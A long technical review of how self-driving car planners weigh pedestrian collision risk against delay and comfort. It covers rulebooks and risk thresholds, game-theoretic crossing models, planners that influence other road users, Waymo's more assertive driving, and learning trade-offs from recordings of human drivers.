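The car can keep its speed, brake gently at 1 m/s², brake to a stop at 4.5 m/s², or keep its speed and move 1 m out of its lane to leave room. The top rule is to avoid pedestrians, and its score is the square of the impact speed. Staying in the lane comes next. Below that are keeping traffic moving, scored by comparing the car's lowest speed with the speed limit, and comfort, which penalises braking harder than 1 m/s². Neither of these last two ranks above the other.

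| Manoeuvre | Chance that someone enters | Collision score if they do | Expected collision score | Lane | Traffic flow | Comfort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep speed | 0.1% | 225 | 0.225 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Brake gently | 1% | 175 | 1.75 | 0 | 1.77 | 0 |
| Stop | 2% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 15 | 12.25 |
| Move over | 0.1% | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Gentle braking reduces the collision score by 22 percent if a pedestrian enters the road, but it makes a pedestrian ten times as likely to enter. The expected score rises from 0.001 × 225 = 0.225 to 0.01 × 175 = 1.75. A planner that treated the pedestrians' behaviour as fixed would wrongly conclude that braking gently was safer than keeping speed.

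The best manoeuvre depends on the risk measure and the threshold. In the table below, the threshold for leaving the lane is less than 1 m, and the thresholds for traffic flow and comfort are zero. Some of the combinations shown follow from the paper's numbers but do not appear in its discussion.

| Risk measure for collisions | Collision threshold | Best manoeuvre |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score | 0.225 or more | Keep speed |
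| Expected score | Below 0.225 | Stop |
| VaR at α = 0.999 or lower | 0 | Keep speed |
| VaR at α above 0.999, or worst case | Below 175 | Stop |
| VaR at α above 0.999, or worst case | At least 175, below 225 | Brake gently |
| CVaR at α above about 0.9987 | At least 175, but below the CVaR of keeping speed | Brake gently |

If designers allow the car to leave its lane by 1 m or more, moving over breaks no rule. Moving over then ranks first in every row, tied with keeping speed where that is also acceptable.

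The paper gives the CVaR result without a collision threshold, but gentle braking needs one to rank first. With a threshold of zero, stopping and moving over would both rank above it. The required threshold of 175 corresponds to hitting a pedestrian at 13.2 m/s, or about 48 km/h. In this example, gentle braking ranks first only if the designers accept that impact in the worst cases.

With a chance constraint set at the illustrative risk budget, the car would stop or move over. Moving over looks harmless partly because the example has no oncoming traffic and no rule about hitting other vehicles. An incident in Romania inspired the example. A Tesla swerved into the opposite lane to avoid a person who had fallen onto the road, and hit an oncoming car.

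In the example, the car also commits to one manoeuvre for the whole 25 m. A car that replans could brake gently for 10 m and then brake hard if someone stepped out. At 8 m/s², it would need 12.8 m of the remaining 15 m to stop. The 1 percent chance that someone enters is therefore not the chance of a crash, and the scores for gentle braking and keeping speed are too pessimistic for such a car. The example shows the choice a designer has to make, but developers cannot use it to pick a manoeuvre, because the scenario probabilities are also only illustrative.

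The paper also proves that the rankings cannot be circular, with A better than B, B better than C and C better than A. If a rejected trajectory does better on one rule, the chosen trajectory must do better on another rule that has higher priority, equal priority or no set order relative to the first. After a crash, engineers could therefore tell an investigator which rule and which threshold led to the decision.

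### Trivial gains and new thresholds

Strict ranking is appealing because no amount of comfort can make up for hitting someone, but it lets the smallest improvement in safety override everything else. Suppose one trajectory has a collision probability of 1.00 in 10 million and another has 1.01 in 10 million but saves a minute. Under a strict ranking, the planner picks the slower one to avoid a risk of 1 in a billion. At the US transport department values that Goodall cited in 2016, this uses 22 cents of a passenger's time to avoid about 1 cent of risk, even if every collision is fatal. No pedestrian predictor is accurate enough to tell these two probabilities apart, so the difference the planner acts on may be due to errors in its estimates.

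A threshold solves this problem. With a threshold of 5 in 10 million, both trajectories are acceptable and the car takes the faster one. But somebody has to choose the threshold, which has as much influence as a weight in a weighted sum, and the ranking provides no way to check whether the number is reasonable.

Thresholds also make the planner pass up safety gains that would add little delay. It treats a trajectory with a risk of 4.9 in 10 million as equally safe as one at 0.1 in 10 million, so it will take the riskier one to save a tenth of a second. If it does this at every crosswalk, the fleet will use almost its entire risk budget on planning decisions and leave almost none for faulty sensors and brakes.

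A better design would combine the methods. It would limit the risk to each person, then choose among the trajectories that meet the limit using a weighted sum that still includes collision risk. With a collision weight of 8 million, reducing the collision risk from 4.9 to 0.1 in 10 million would improve the score by 3.84 points, so the planner would accept up to 3.84 seconds of delay for the safer trajectory. If no trajectory met the limit, the planner would choose the least bad one using a ranking that puts harm to people first. This design still needs a limit and a set of weights, but an error in a comfort weight could no longer push the estimated risk above the limit if any trajectory meets it.

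### Finding the best trajectory in time

The usual way to apply a strict ranking is to optimise the top rule, keep that result fixed, and then optimise the next. Penlington and colleagues point out that this is short-sighted. For example, a planner that first optimises only for avoiding collisions might start with a trajectory that passes just in front of a pedestrian, and adjust it until the car accelerates clear of them. Slowing down to pass behind could be just as safe and much more comfortable, but comfort isn't part of the objective when the planner selects which way to go.

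Their alternative starts with a weighted sum and gradually reduces the weights of the lower-priority rules. With three rules, one possible version is

F = r_0 + r_1 / k + r_2 / k²

When k is 1, all three rules influence the search. When k is 100, the second rule has a hundredth of the first rule's weight and the third has a ten-thousandth. Comfort can therefore influence the early search, but safety dominates as k grows. For any two fixed trajectories, the sum agrees with the strict ranking once k is large enough. The method did better than rule-by-rule optimisation in a driving case study, but it is proven only to approach points where small changes no longer improve the top rule, and those may not be the best trajectories overall.

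*Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (Wongpiromsarn, September 2026) presents an algorithm for rulebooks with risk measures and thresholds. The algorithm treats the risk calculation as a black box, proposing a plan and getting back a risk score for each rule. It assumes that a small change to a plan can change the score by only a limited amount. For example, if a plan scores 3 and the scores of nearby plans can differ from that by at most 1, they all score at least 2. If the algorithm has already found a plan that scores 1.5, it can discard that whole group without testing the other plans in it.

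The algorithm works down the priority levels and keeps the plans that could still be the best. It can stop at any time and return its best plan so far, with a bound on how far that plan could be from the best at each level. This is useful in a car that has to produce a new plan several times a second.

Wongpiromsarn tested the algorithm on a simulated highway merge between two cars, with all three vehicles travelling at about 15 m/s. The rules, from highest to lowest priority, covered collisions, forcing the rear car to brake, keeping a three-second gap, and comfort. With a limit of 50 milliseconds, the algorithm found its final plan within 22 milliseconds. That plan met the thresholds for the first three rules and exceeded the comfort threshold by 0.40, compared with 0.60 for the starting plan.

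Those times exclude the risk calculations. Each run had about 370 of them, and each calculation of collision risk used 200 simulated futures. Wongpiromsarn expects a neural network to replace the simulation in practice, but the bounds do not yet account for the network's errors or for the limited number of simulated futures. The bounds also depend on the assumed limit on how quickly risk changes, which is estimated from samples.

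The thresholds were also looser than the names of the rules suggest. The rule for a three-second gap allowed a shortfall of two seconds. The collision rule used CVaR, and allowed an average overlap between vehicles of 1.5 cm across the worst 5 percent of futures, or ten out of 200. A plan with a 15 cm overlap in one future and none in the others would meet that threshold, although it crashes once in 200 attempts, which is 10,000 times the illustrative risk budget.

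The search could be easier at a crosswalk, because a turning car mostly has to choose its speed, while the merge plan had eight adjustable numbers. But the risk calculation would be much harder, because 200 simulated futures are far too few to detect crashes as rare as the risk budget requires.

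## Making the car assertive when people react to it

A planner with a sensible objective and accurate predictions can still fail to make progress because its predictions leave out how people in a crowd make room for one another. Trautman and Krause (2010) studied this cause of the freezing robot problem in *Unfreezing the robot*. In a dense enough crowd, a planner that treats people as moving obstacles stops the robot or has it make needless evasive manoeuvres.

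Uncertainty explains part of this. If a planner's estimate of a person's walking speed has a standard deviation of 0.3 m/s, the standard deviation of its position estimate grows to 0.3 m after one second and 1.5 m after five. The area it must avoid around each person grows until the areas merge and block the road. But better forecasts do not solve the problem, as Trautman (2013) points out in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*. People walking shoulder to shoulder leave no gap even if the planner knows their paths exactly, although they would step apart for someone coming the other way. In one of his test runs, a robot hit a wall while trying to stay clear of people.

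Trautman's solution was to predict everyone's path together, including the robot's. His model starts with a range of likely paths for each person and gives more weight to combinations in which nobody collides, so the predicted paths bend around one another. The robot then follows its own part of the prediction. He tested this in 488 runs in a Caltech cafeteria at busy times. At densities near one person per square metre, the robot did about as well as it did when people steered it by remote control. A planner that ignored cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often. These are strong results for a small robot, but a car that wrongly predicts someone will move could kill them, whereas the robot would usually only bump into them.

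### Counting on others to give way

A car's planner can use the same idea by predicting separately how people will respond to each candidate trajectory. This takes a lot of computation, so the planner in *INTERACT* (2026) makes one prediction for each of the car's possible intentions and then refines the trajectory within each. It assumes that people respond to what the car seems to intend, not to the exact trajectory. This assumption may be too simple at a crosswalk, because a pedestrian might wait when a car brakes gently but step out when it brakes hard.

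Predicting reactions can also make a car dangerous. Suppose a model predicts that 40 percent of pedestrians will walk on if the car slows, but only 2 percent will if it holds 6 m/s. Holding speed then appears to prevent most conflicts, so the objective rewards driving at people. But if a fifth of the pedestrians haven't noticed the car, and 40 percent of those walk on whatever the car does, then at least 8 percent of all pedestrians will walk on when it holds speed, four times the prediction.

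*Contingencies from Observations* (2021) warns that planners can become "overconfident" if they assume that they control everyone else's actions. For a left turn, it instead has the car enter the intersection, which influences the oncoming driver. The car then turns if it sees that driver yield and waits otherwise.

### A crossing game

Game theory helps to explain why a car that always yields may have trouble making progress. Suppose a car and a pedestrian reach a crosswalk together. Waiting costs each of them 1 point, going first costs nothing, and a crash costs the pedestrian 1,000. The pedestrian's costs are:

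| | Car yields | Car goes |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian waits | 1 | 1 |
| Pedestrian goes | 0 | 1,000 |

If the car fails to yield with probability q, the pedestrian's expected loss is 1,000 × q from going and 1 from waiting. When the car always yields, q is zero and the pedestrian should always go. When q is 1 in 1,000, the two expected losses are equal, and at any higher value the pedestrian should wait.

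Human drivers create this risk unintentionally, because some are drunk or looking at their phones. To create it on purpose, a designer would have to program the car to keep driving at a person it has detected once in every 1,000 times that somebody steps out. That rate is 2,000 times the illustrative risk budget. If pedestrians stepped out in only 1 percent of a fleet's 8 million weekly encounters, the cars would hit 80 people a week.

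No designer could defend a policy of sometimes running over pedestrians who step in front of the car. The policy would deter people only if they knew about it, so the company would have to announce it. The threat is also hard to believe, because once a pedestrian has stepped out, the car can avoid a short wait only by causing a crash.

The figure of 1,000 is also far too low for a death. By the US transport department values used earlier, a death is as bad as about 850 million three-second waits. A pedestrian who weighed the risks by those values would wait even for a very reliable car, because its brakes or sensors might fail. People who step out in front of robotaxis are probably relying on what they have seen the cars do. Designers may therefore be able to discourage them by changing how the car looks and moves, without making it more likely to hit anyone.

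A milder penalty has to be more frequent to have the same effect. If a car stopping uncomfortably close is a 10-point penalty for the pedestrian, it has to happen in 10 percent of conflicts to make the pedestrian indifferent. If the penalty is 2 points, it has to happen in half of conflicts. The milder penalty replaces the threat of injury with discomfort, but the car still has to come close to people, so this is safe only at very low speed.

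### Testing the game with a real vehicle

Fox, Camara and colleagues (2018), in *When Should the Chicken Cross the Road?*, developed a version of the game with many turns, known as Sequential Chicken. The car and the pedestrian approach the same point along two rows of squares. On each turn, both choose at the same time whether to move one square (slow) or two (fast). If the car is y squares away and the pedestrian is x squares away, the value of their position is

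V(y, x) = the value of a game with outcomes V(y−1, x−1), V(y−1, x−2), V(y−2, x−1) and V(y−2, x−2)

The calculation starts from the crossing point, where the outcome is known, and works backwards. In the solution, each player is unlikely to slow down when they are far apart, and the probability of slowing rises towards one half as they get closer. As soon as one slows and the other doesn't, the faster one goes first. There is always a small chance that neither slows, which gives each a reason to yield.

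In *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, Soni and Fox (2026) report what they call the first test of this approach with a real self-driving vehicle. The vehicle was limited to 0.2 m/s and carried a passenger who could stop it at any moment by releasing a switch. Because the vehicle was so slow, the 27 volunteers had to take small steps that cut their speed to less than a third of their usual pace. Each volunteer crossed 20 times.

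The pedestrian went first in 57 percent of the conflicts and the vehicle in 43 percent. This split is weak evidence of who would go first on a street, because the experimenters started the vehicle closer after the pedestrian went first and further away after the vehicle did, which pushes the results towards an even split. Every crossing used the same controller, so the experiment doesn't show that the vehicle made better progress than one that always yields.

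The model fitted the volunteers' choices best when it treated a crash as only as bad as losing 3 seconds. Soni and Fox suggest that people were avoiding the discomfort of a close pass as well as a collision. This is plausible, but the volunteers also knew that a passenger was ready to stop the vehicle, and at 0.2 m/s they had little reason to fear injury. The passenger made three emergency stops, and the volunteers involved said they had deliberately been testing whether the passenger would react. They said they would have been less aggressive without the passenger there.

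### Do people exploit cautious cars?

Millard-Ball (2018), in *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities*, predicted that pedestrians would take advantage of self-driving cars' caution. In his summary for Planetizen, *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles*, he explains that pedestrians usually yield today even when they have the right of way, because the driver might be inattentive or drunk. If they know that a self-driving car will stop, they can cross whenever it has enough room to brake. According to UC Santa Cruz, where he worked, neighbourhoods might become better places to walk, and self-driving cars might become less popular because they are slow in cities.

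*Game Theoretic Analysis of Road User Safety Scenarios Involving Autonomous Vehicles* (2018) reached a similar conclusion for cyclists as well as pedestrians. But both predictions assume that the car always stops when it can. Millard-Ball's also assumes that people can recognise a self-driving car, as The Drive's *Pedestrians Could Bully Self-Driving Cars into Traffic Jam Hell* notes. Someone who can't tell whether a car has a human driver still has a reason to wait.

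People have since reportedly taken advantage of these cars. In *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxi* (2026), an interview study, passengers described robotaxis as overly cautious. One said that other drivers dared to cut in front of the car because it would not compete for a lane. Carscoops' *PSA* describes a video from September 2026 in which a man hid behind a pole and jumped out in front of a Tesla Cybercab. The car stopped each time he tried to provoke it, and a driver behind it got stuck.

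These reports show that some people exploit cautious cars, but they don't show how many do or whether pedestrians step out more often for robotaxis than for human drivers. Commuters who have learned not to wait matter more for traffic than people who jump out for a video, because the commuters' habit could spread to everyone who crosses at a busy corner.

Self-driving cars may become easier to recognise. Land Line's *DOT clearing path for driverless vehicles* reports that the US road safety regulator has proposed a standard for optional cyan lamps that show when a car is driving itself. One public commenter warned that drivers might cut in front of such cars or force them to yield. But pedestrians who saw the lamps would also know not to look for a driver's wave or nod, so the lamps could prevent some misunderstandings even if some people took advantage of the cars.

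### Planning to influence other drivers

Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, built a planner that uses other drivers' reactions to get what it wants. The planner models the human driver as choosing the best response to the car's plan:

u_H*(x, u_R) = the human action u_H that maximises R_H(x, u_R, u_H)

Here x is the state of the road, u_R is the car's plan, and R_H is the human's reward, which the researchers inferred from human driving. The car chooses the u_R that maximises its own reward, R_R(x, u_R, u_H*(x, u_R)), which depends on the human's predicted response to that plan.

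This planner may merge in front of a human driver because it predicts that the driver will brake, whereas a planner that treats the human as a moving obstacle merges behind. In other situations the car blocked two lanes to make a driver move to a third, or reversed slightly at an intersection to get the other driver to go first. The planner found these manoeuvres because they improved its score; nobody programmed them as signals. A user study suggested that they could influence real people.

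The formula for u_H* assumes that the human always chooses the best response. A more realistic version makes the probability of each action proportional to e raised to the power of its reward. If braking has a reward of −1 for the human driver and failing to brake has a reward of −5, the driver fails to brake 1.8 percent of the time. A planner that counts only the best response leaves out that 1.8 percent, which is 36,000 times the illustrative risk budget. Each of those cases could be a crash if the car hasn't kept a way to avoid the driver.

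*Planning for cars that coordinate with people* (Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues, 2018) extended the method so that the car could test what kind of driver it faced. The planner gets a reward for reducing its uncertainty about the driver, measured by entropy. If it assigns equal probability to the driver being attentive or distracted, the entropy is 1 bit. If the car edges forward and the driver's response raises the probability of "attentive" to 90 percent, the entropy falls by 0.53 bits, to 0.47. In the study, this reward led the car to inch forward at an intersection to see whether it could go.

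A later overview, *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles*, describes such planning as more assertive, more efficient and "in many settings safer". Getting a driver to brake can help both the driver and the car if it settles who goes first. But cutting in front of someone just to save time forces them to avoid a crash, so the objective needs a courtesy term to discourage this.

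### Social value orientation

Some drivers are more willing to yield than others. Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues (2019), in *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles*, represented this with social value orientation, a measure from psychology of how much people care about others' outcomes compared with their own. They write a driver's total reward as

g = cos(φ) × r_self + sin(φ) × r_other

The angle φ sets the balance between the two rewards. Suppose an oncoming driver can let a car turn left, which would cost the driver 1 second and save the turning car 3 seconds. The driver's score is −cos(φ) for yielding and −3 sin(φ) for going:

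| Orientation | φ | Score for yielding | Score for going | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altruistic | 90° | 0 | −3 | Yield |
| Prosocial | 45° | −0.71 | −2.12 | Yield |
| Egoistic | 0° | −1 | 0 | Go |
| Competitive | −45° | −0.71 | 2.12 | Go |

In this example, any driver with an angle between about 18° and 90° yields. The car can't observe a driver's angle directly, so it predicts the driver's movements for a range of angles and picks the angle whose prediction best matches what the driver does. It can then predict whether the driver will yield and plan its turn.

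Schwarting and colleagues tested these predictions on 92 merges recorded on a US highway. Their baseline model treated other cars as obstacles keeping to their lanes. Compared with this baseline, assuming that all drivers were egoistic reduced the prediction error by about 5 percent, using the best fixed angle for each driver reduced it by 18 percent, and updating the angle during the merge reduced it by 25 percent. In one merge, the estimated angle rose when a driver who had first refused to leave a gap dropped back. Merging drivers were more competitive than those already on the highway.

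The researchers also simulated a left turn, in which the car waited for two egoistic drivers and turned when an altruistic one slowed down. This shows how the method works, but the simulated drivers followed the same theory that the method relies on. A real driver may slow down to read a street sign, and the planner could mistake this for altruism. It should keep checking that the driver is yielding and leave enough room to stop if they aren't. The 25 percent improvement is for cars on a highway, so we can infer little from it about pedestrians, who can stop or turn within a step.

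### A planner that persuades

*Planning Persuasive Trajectories Based on a Leader-Follower Game Model* (He, Dong and Li, 2025) presents a planner designed to change a human driver's mind about who goes first. In its model, each driver is a leader or a follower. A follower chooses the trajectory with the best worst-case outcome, which usually means yielding. A leader goes ahead, expecting the other driver to be a follower. The car estimates which role the human has taken and predicts the chance that they will switch roles in response to its plan.

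The planner's chance constraint allows a probability of at most 0.02 that the vehicles' positions will come within 7.5 m of each other during the next five seconds. The researchers tested it at a simulated intersection, where the car started 20 m away at 4 m/s and the human driver started at a similar distance and speed. They ran each case 1,000 times:

| Human's starting role | True willingness to switch | Willingness assumed by the car | Car goes first |
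|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | 1.00 | 1.00 | 87.8% |
| Leader | 0.30 | 1.00 | 78.1% |
| Leader | 1.00 | 0.98 | 78.9% |
| Leader | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0% |
| Follower | 1.00 | 0.95 | 38.9% |

When the car instead started as a follower that could not influence the human, it never went ahead of a leader. The new planner therefore persuaded simulated drivers to yield. There were no collisions or violations of the safety distance, although 1,000 runs without a collision rule out only collision rates above about 3 in 1,000.

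The constraint largely determined how assertive the car was. When the planner assumed a willingness of 0.98, the chance that the human would not switch was 2 percent, exactly at the limit. At 0.95 the chance was 5 percent, above the limit, so the planner stopped trying to persuade leaders. He and colleagues acknowledge that the 2 percent limit causes this sudden change. If a designer loosened the limit to 5 percent to improve traffic flow, a car that never pushed could start doing so most of the time.

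The case with a true willingness of 0.30 shows a weakness in the constraint. It limits only the risk that the planner calculates, and that calculation is wrong if the planner's model of people is wrong. Here the planner assumed that the human would certainly switch, so it calculated no risk from a refusal. The simulated driver may have had several chances to switch, and the car could replan, so nothing went wrong.

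The limit is also much too loose for a crosswalk. It is 40,000 times the illustrative risk budget, although it applies to coming within 7.5 m rather than to crashing. No planner can predict a stranger's response reliably enough to meet the budget just by influencing what they do, so the car must still be able to stop while it tries.

Later planners also try to control this kind of overconfidence. *Driving is a Game* (2025) gives the example of a car that moves slightly towards the next lane to get a driver there to yield. The paper's planner estimates its confidence in how others will behave and uses that estimate to set how quickly it updates its plan.

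### Edging forward

A self-driving car can influence people by edging forward while remaining able to stop. In Michigan Public's *Why does it feel so weird to ride in a driverless car?*, Waymo's head of design, Ryan Powell, said the company's cars "might nudge a little bit forward" to signal an upcoming turn to drivers and pedestrians.

In the running example, the car could slow to 3 m/s as it approaches the crosswalk. With a 0.2-second delay and gentle braking, it would then need 2.85 m to stop. Closer to the crosswalk it could slow to 1 m/s, from which it needs only 0.45 m. The car can continue if the pedestrian stays at the kerb, but it stops before the crosswalk if they step forward. The pedestrian can see that the car is trying to proceed, and the car can detect whether they will cross before it enters their path.

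The signal works best on people who are undecided. Someone who knows that the car will always stop can ignore the signal, and more people will learn to ignore it the more often the car edges forward and then gives way. A blind pedestrian may not notice it. The car also has to stay off the crosswalk while people are using it, so edging forward can't guarantee that the car will be able to turn at a very crowded corner. A traffic light with a separate turning phase would help more there.

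### Waymo's change in 2025

Waymo made its cars more assertive in 2025. *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025), a Wall Street Journal article from 2 December, describes what people in San Francisco noticed. Two Waymo cars changed lanes together in a tunnel. Another set off from a four-way stop alongside the car next to it instead of waiting its turn, then changed lanes without signalling. A regular passenger said the cars now passed closer to other vehicles than a human driver would, but had become agile enough for her to take them downtown.

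Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management at Waymo, told Bindley that the company had been trying to make its cars "confidently assertive". He said this was necessary to expand the service in San Francisco, because cars that are too passive disrupt traffic. He also said the cars now cross a double yellow line to get around a stopped delivery truck instead of blocking the road.

Ludwick's argument is strong for a blocked lane, where waiting holds up everyone behind and the car can check for oncoming traffic before it moves. It is much weaker for failing to signal, which saves no time and makes the car harder to predict. Keeping traffic moving also does not obviously justify an illegal U-turn, for which police in San Bruno stopped a Waymo car in September 2025. They could not issue a ticket because California law did not yet let them cite a car without a driver.

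Some residents objected. Marc Schreiber was on a crosswalk when a Waymo car began to accelerate as soon as he had passed its front. He was startled and said he preferred the cars when they followed the law strictly. The risk to him may have been small, because a car that has just started moving can stop within a short distance. But he had done nothing to exploit the car, and using discomfort to discourage people who push in front of cars will also affect people who are simply crossing.

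Cossette Drossler heard from a friend that a Waymo car had slowed at an intersection without fully stopping. She makes rolling stops herself when she thinks it is safe, but she did not entirely trust the car to judge the risk. Waymo says it designs its cars to stop fully, and Tesla has had to recall software that let its cars roll through stop signs.

Waymo told Bindley that its cars had 91 percent fewer crashes involving serious injury than human drivers. That figure covers years of cautious driving as well as the new behaviour, so it can't show whether the change was safe. Waymo's later figures for pedestrian injury crashes give no sign of a large increase in harm, but they are also cumulative, so a small increase might not be visible in them. A better test would compare the old and new software on the same streets and count crashes, close passes, hard braking and pedestrians who stepped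 back.

### Letting passengers choose the style

Schwarting and colleagues suggest that a user could set the car's social value orientation, or that the car could adjust it to the situation, for example by becoming more competitive when it merges. People already choose taxis and routes based on how much of a hurry they are in, and some passengers would accept a slower ride for gentler braking.

But the angle also sets how much weight the car gives to people outside it. Suppose r_self is minus the delay in seconds and r_other is minus 8 million times the probability of hitting a pedestrian. At 45°, the car accepts a collision risk of up to 5 in 10 million to avoid a 4-second wait, which just meets the illustrative budget. If the passenger turns the angle down to 10°, the car accepts up to 28 in 10 million, almost six times as much. At 0°, it ignores the risk to the pedestrian.

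A passenger in a hurry should not be able to accept more risk on behalf of the person on the crosswalk. Designers can let passengers choose how strongly the car accelerates, how often it changes lanes to save time and how early it starts to brake, as long as every setting meets the same limits on risk to others. These limits reduce how much time the settings can save, since much of the delay at a busy intersection comes from waiting for other people.

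## Learning the trade-offs from human driving

Designers who don't want to choose every weight by hand can infer the weights from recordings of people driving. They can also train a network to copy the driving without a weighted objective, or ask people to rate the car's manoeuvres. With all three methods, the car's balance between risk and delay comes from the data, so faults in the data affect it too.

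### Inferring weights from drivers' choices

Inverse reinforcement learning searches for the objective that would make observed human driving the best choice. Engineers start by choosing features, which are measurable properties of a trajectory. *Conditional Predictive Behavior Planning with Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Human-like Autonomous Driving* (2022) uses features for travel speed, ride comfort, traffic rules and safety. The objective is a weighted sum of these features, and the engineers look for the weights that best explain the observed driving.

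Drivers don't always pick the trajectory with the lowest cost, so the method uses the same exponential rule as the earlier model of how drivers respond to the car. Here engineers call it the maximum-entropy formula, which *X-MEN* (2022) credits to a 2008 paper by Ziebart and colleagues:

P(i) = e^(−c_i) / Σ_j e^(−c_j)

Here c_i is the cost of trajectory i, and the sum runs over every trajectory the driver could have chosen. Each extra point of cost makes a trajectory about 2.7 times less likely.

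Suppose drivers in the running example either slow to 3 m/s and pass 0.3 seconds behind the pedestrian, or slow to 2 m/s and arrive 1.25 seconds later. Each second of delay adds 1 penalty point, and passing less than a second behind someone adds an unknown w points. The formula predicts the share of drivers who pass close as 1 / (1 + e^(w − 1.25)). If 70 of 100 recorded drivers passed close, w = 1 fits badly because it predicts only 56 percent. The best fit is w = 0.4, which predicts 70 percent and means that these drivers treat a close pass as being as bad as 0.4 seconds of delay.

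A planner that uses this weight would drive worse than the drivers the weight was learned from. The planner always picks the option with the lowest penalty, which is 0.4 points for the close pass and 1.25 for the extra delay. It would therefore pass close every time, although 30 percent of the drivers held back.

In practice, engineers have to fit several weights, and there are far too many possible trajectories to add up. *Driving Behavior Modeling using Naturalistic Human Driving Data with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) sums over only a limited number of generated trajectories that begin in the same state as the recorded one. The fitted weights then depend on which alternatives engineers include. If they leave out slowing to 2 m/s, a driver who passes 0.3 seconds behind the pedestrian may seem to have taken the safest option available.

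Traditional methods also assume that one cost function explains every driver, as *Expressing Diverse Human Driving Behavior with Probabilistic Rewards and Online Inference* (2020) points out. *Efficient Sampling-Based Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Application to Autonomous Driving* (2020) describes its learned reward as an average over the people in the data. If some drivers are reckless and the rest are careful, that average allows more risk than the careful drivers would take.

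### Adding the driver's attitude to risk

The standard method assumes that drivers care only about average cost. *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Semi- and Non-Parametric Methods* (Singh, Lacotte and colleagues, 2017) also infers how strongly each driver reacts to bad outcomes. Its model assumes that the driver considers a range of probabilities for each event and plans for the worst combination. Suppose a crash costs 10 points and happens if the car ahead brakes, which has a true probability of 0.3. The average cost is 3 points, but a driver who allows for probabilities of up to 0.85 acts as if it were 8.5.

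The researchers tested the method on ten people in a driving simulator. Each person had to follow an erratic car as closely as possible without hitting it. Every 1.5 seconds, that car had a 30 percent chance each of carrying on, accelerating or braking, and a 10 percent chance of changing lanes. The researchers fitted the model to one minute of each person's driving and tested it on another minute from the same person.

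One participant stayed about six car lengths back on average. The model inferred that this person gave braking a probability of about 0.5 to 0.85, and it predicted their following distance about 22 percent more accurately than the standard method. It was no more accurate than the standard method for a participant who followed at about three car lengths and seemed indifferent to risk. The experiment shows that modelling attitudes to risk can improve predictions of driving, but the participants were playing a following game in which nobody could get hurt. *Inverse Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (Ratliff and Mazumdar, 2017) develops a related method from behavioural economics and tests it on passengers' responses to ride prices.

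### Impatient or mistaken?

Infinitely many reward functions can explain the same behaviour, according to the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026). For example, an objective that scores every trajectory equally makes any driving optimal. The maximum-entropy formula helps choose among these explanations, but it can't recover how likely the driver thought a crash was, because recordings leave that out.

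A driver goes ahead of a pedestrian if p × C is less than v × T. Here p is the crash probability the driver believes, C is how bad they think a crash would be, v is the value they put on a second, and T is the number of seconds saved. Two drivers with very different values can make the same choice:

| | Driver A | Driver B |
|---|---|---|
| Believed crash probability | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Cost of a crash | 3,000 points | 3,000 points |
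| Value of a second | 1 point | 0.1 points |
| Time saving at which they would go | More than 3 seconds | More than 3 seconds |

Driver A is impatient, while driver B is patient but underestimates the danger. If B's estimates of the danger are always a tenth of A's, both will make the same choices about when to go and when to wait. B's choices might be less consistent, because B sees less at stake, but the method can also fit that by setting B's rationality lower.

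The difference matters to a planner that estimates crash probabilities more accurately than B does. If the true probability is 1 in 1,000, B would have waited had they known. An engineer who assumes that B knew the true figure will conclude that B considers a crash as bad as 3,000 seconds of delay, when B considers it as bad as 30,000. The planner would then accept ten times as much risk as B intended. The same error occurs when drivers don't notice a pedestrian, because the engineer mistakes their inattention for a willingness to take risks.

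Risk-sensitive methods don't remove the ambiguity between caution and misjudgment. In Singh's model, a cautious driver and one who overestimates the danger both act as if bad outcomes were more likely than they are. The researchers didn't tell participants how often the other car would brake, so the person who stayed six car lengths back could have been cautious or could have overestimated the chance of braking.

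Engineers can narrow the possibilities with other evidence. Eye tracking shows whether a driver looked at the pedestrian, and researchers can tell drivers the odds in a simulator study. Driving on empty roads shows how people trade time against comfort, but it doesn't separate C from p.

### Copying drivers without writing an objective

Imitation learning copies what drivers do instead of inferring what they value. In behavioural cloning, its simplest form, engineers train a network to give a high probability to the action that the recorded driver took in each situation. The training score has no term for collisions, so steering 20 cm too far towards a pedestrian can lower the score as much as steering 20 cm too far towards an empty lane.

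Small errors also add up, because a network that drifts slightly off the recorded path reaches positions that no driver in the data was in, so it has no examples of how to recover. The most dangerous situations are also the least common in the data. At the human rate estimated earlier, 0.37 pedestrian injury crashes per million miles, 100,000 miles of driving would contain an average of 0.04 such crashes, so a recording of that size probably shows none.

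*Imitation Is Not Enough* (Lu, Fu et al., 2022), a study led by Waymo, used over 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco to test whether reinforcement learning could help. In reinforcement learning, software learns by trial and error to collect more reward. The researchers maximised the reward plus λ times the imitation score, where λ sets how closely the car should follow human driving. The reward penalised the car only for coming within a metre of another vehicle or the road edge.

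They divided the recordings into ten-second segments, 6.4 million of them for training, and used a classifier to find those most likely to lead to a collision or near miss. They trained all the methods below on the hardest 10 percent of segments. A failure means the car collides or leaves the road.

| Method | Failures in the hardest 1% | Failures in all segments | Distance covered compared with the human driver |
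|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 5.8% | 3.6% | 98% |
| Imitation practised in simulation | 4.2% | 2.5% | 97% |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 4.3% | 5.6% | 71% |
| Imitation plus reinforcement learning | 2.6% | 2.8% | 88% |

The combination failed 38 percent less often than the best imitation method in the hardest segments, but no less often across all segments combined. It also covered less distance, so some of its advantage may come from driving more slowly. Lu and colleagues found that a small reward for progress recovered much of the lost distance with little loss of safety.

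Even the combined method failed about once every six minutes of simulated driving. Some of these failures were artefacts, because the other road users replayed their recorded movements whatever the car did. In 15 of the 40 failures the researchers examined, another road user ran into the car after it departed from the recording. The reward did not include traffic rules, and another seven failures involved a bad merge or driving in the wrong lane, compared with none of the 40 examined for the best imitation method.

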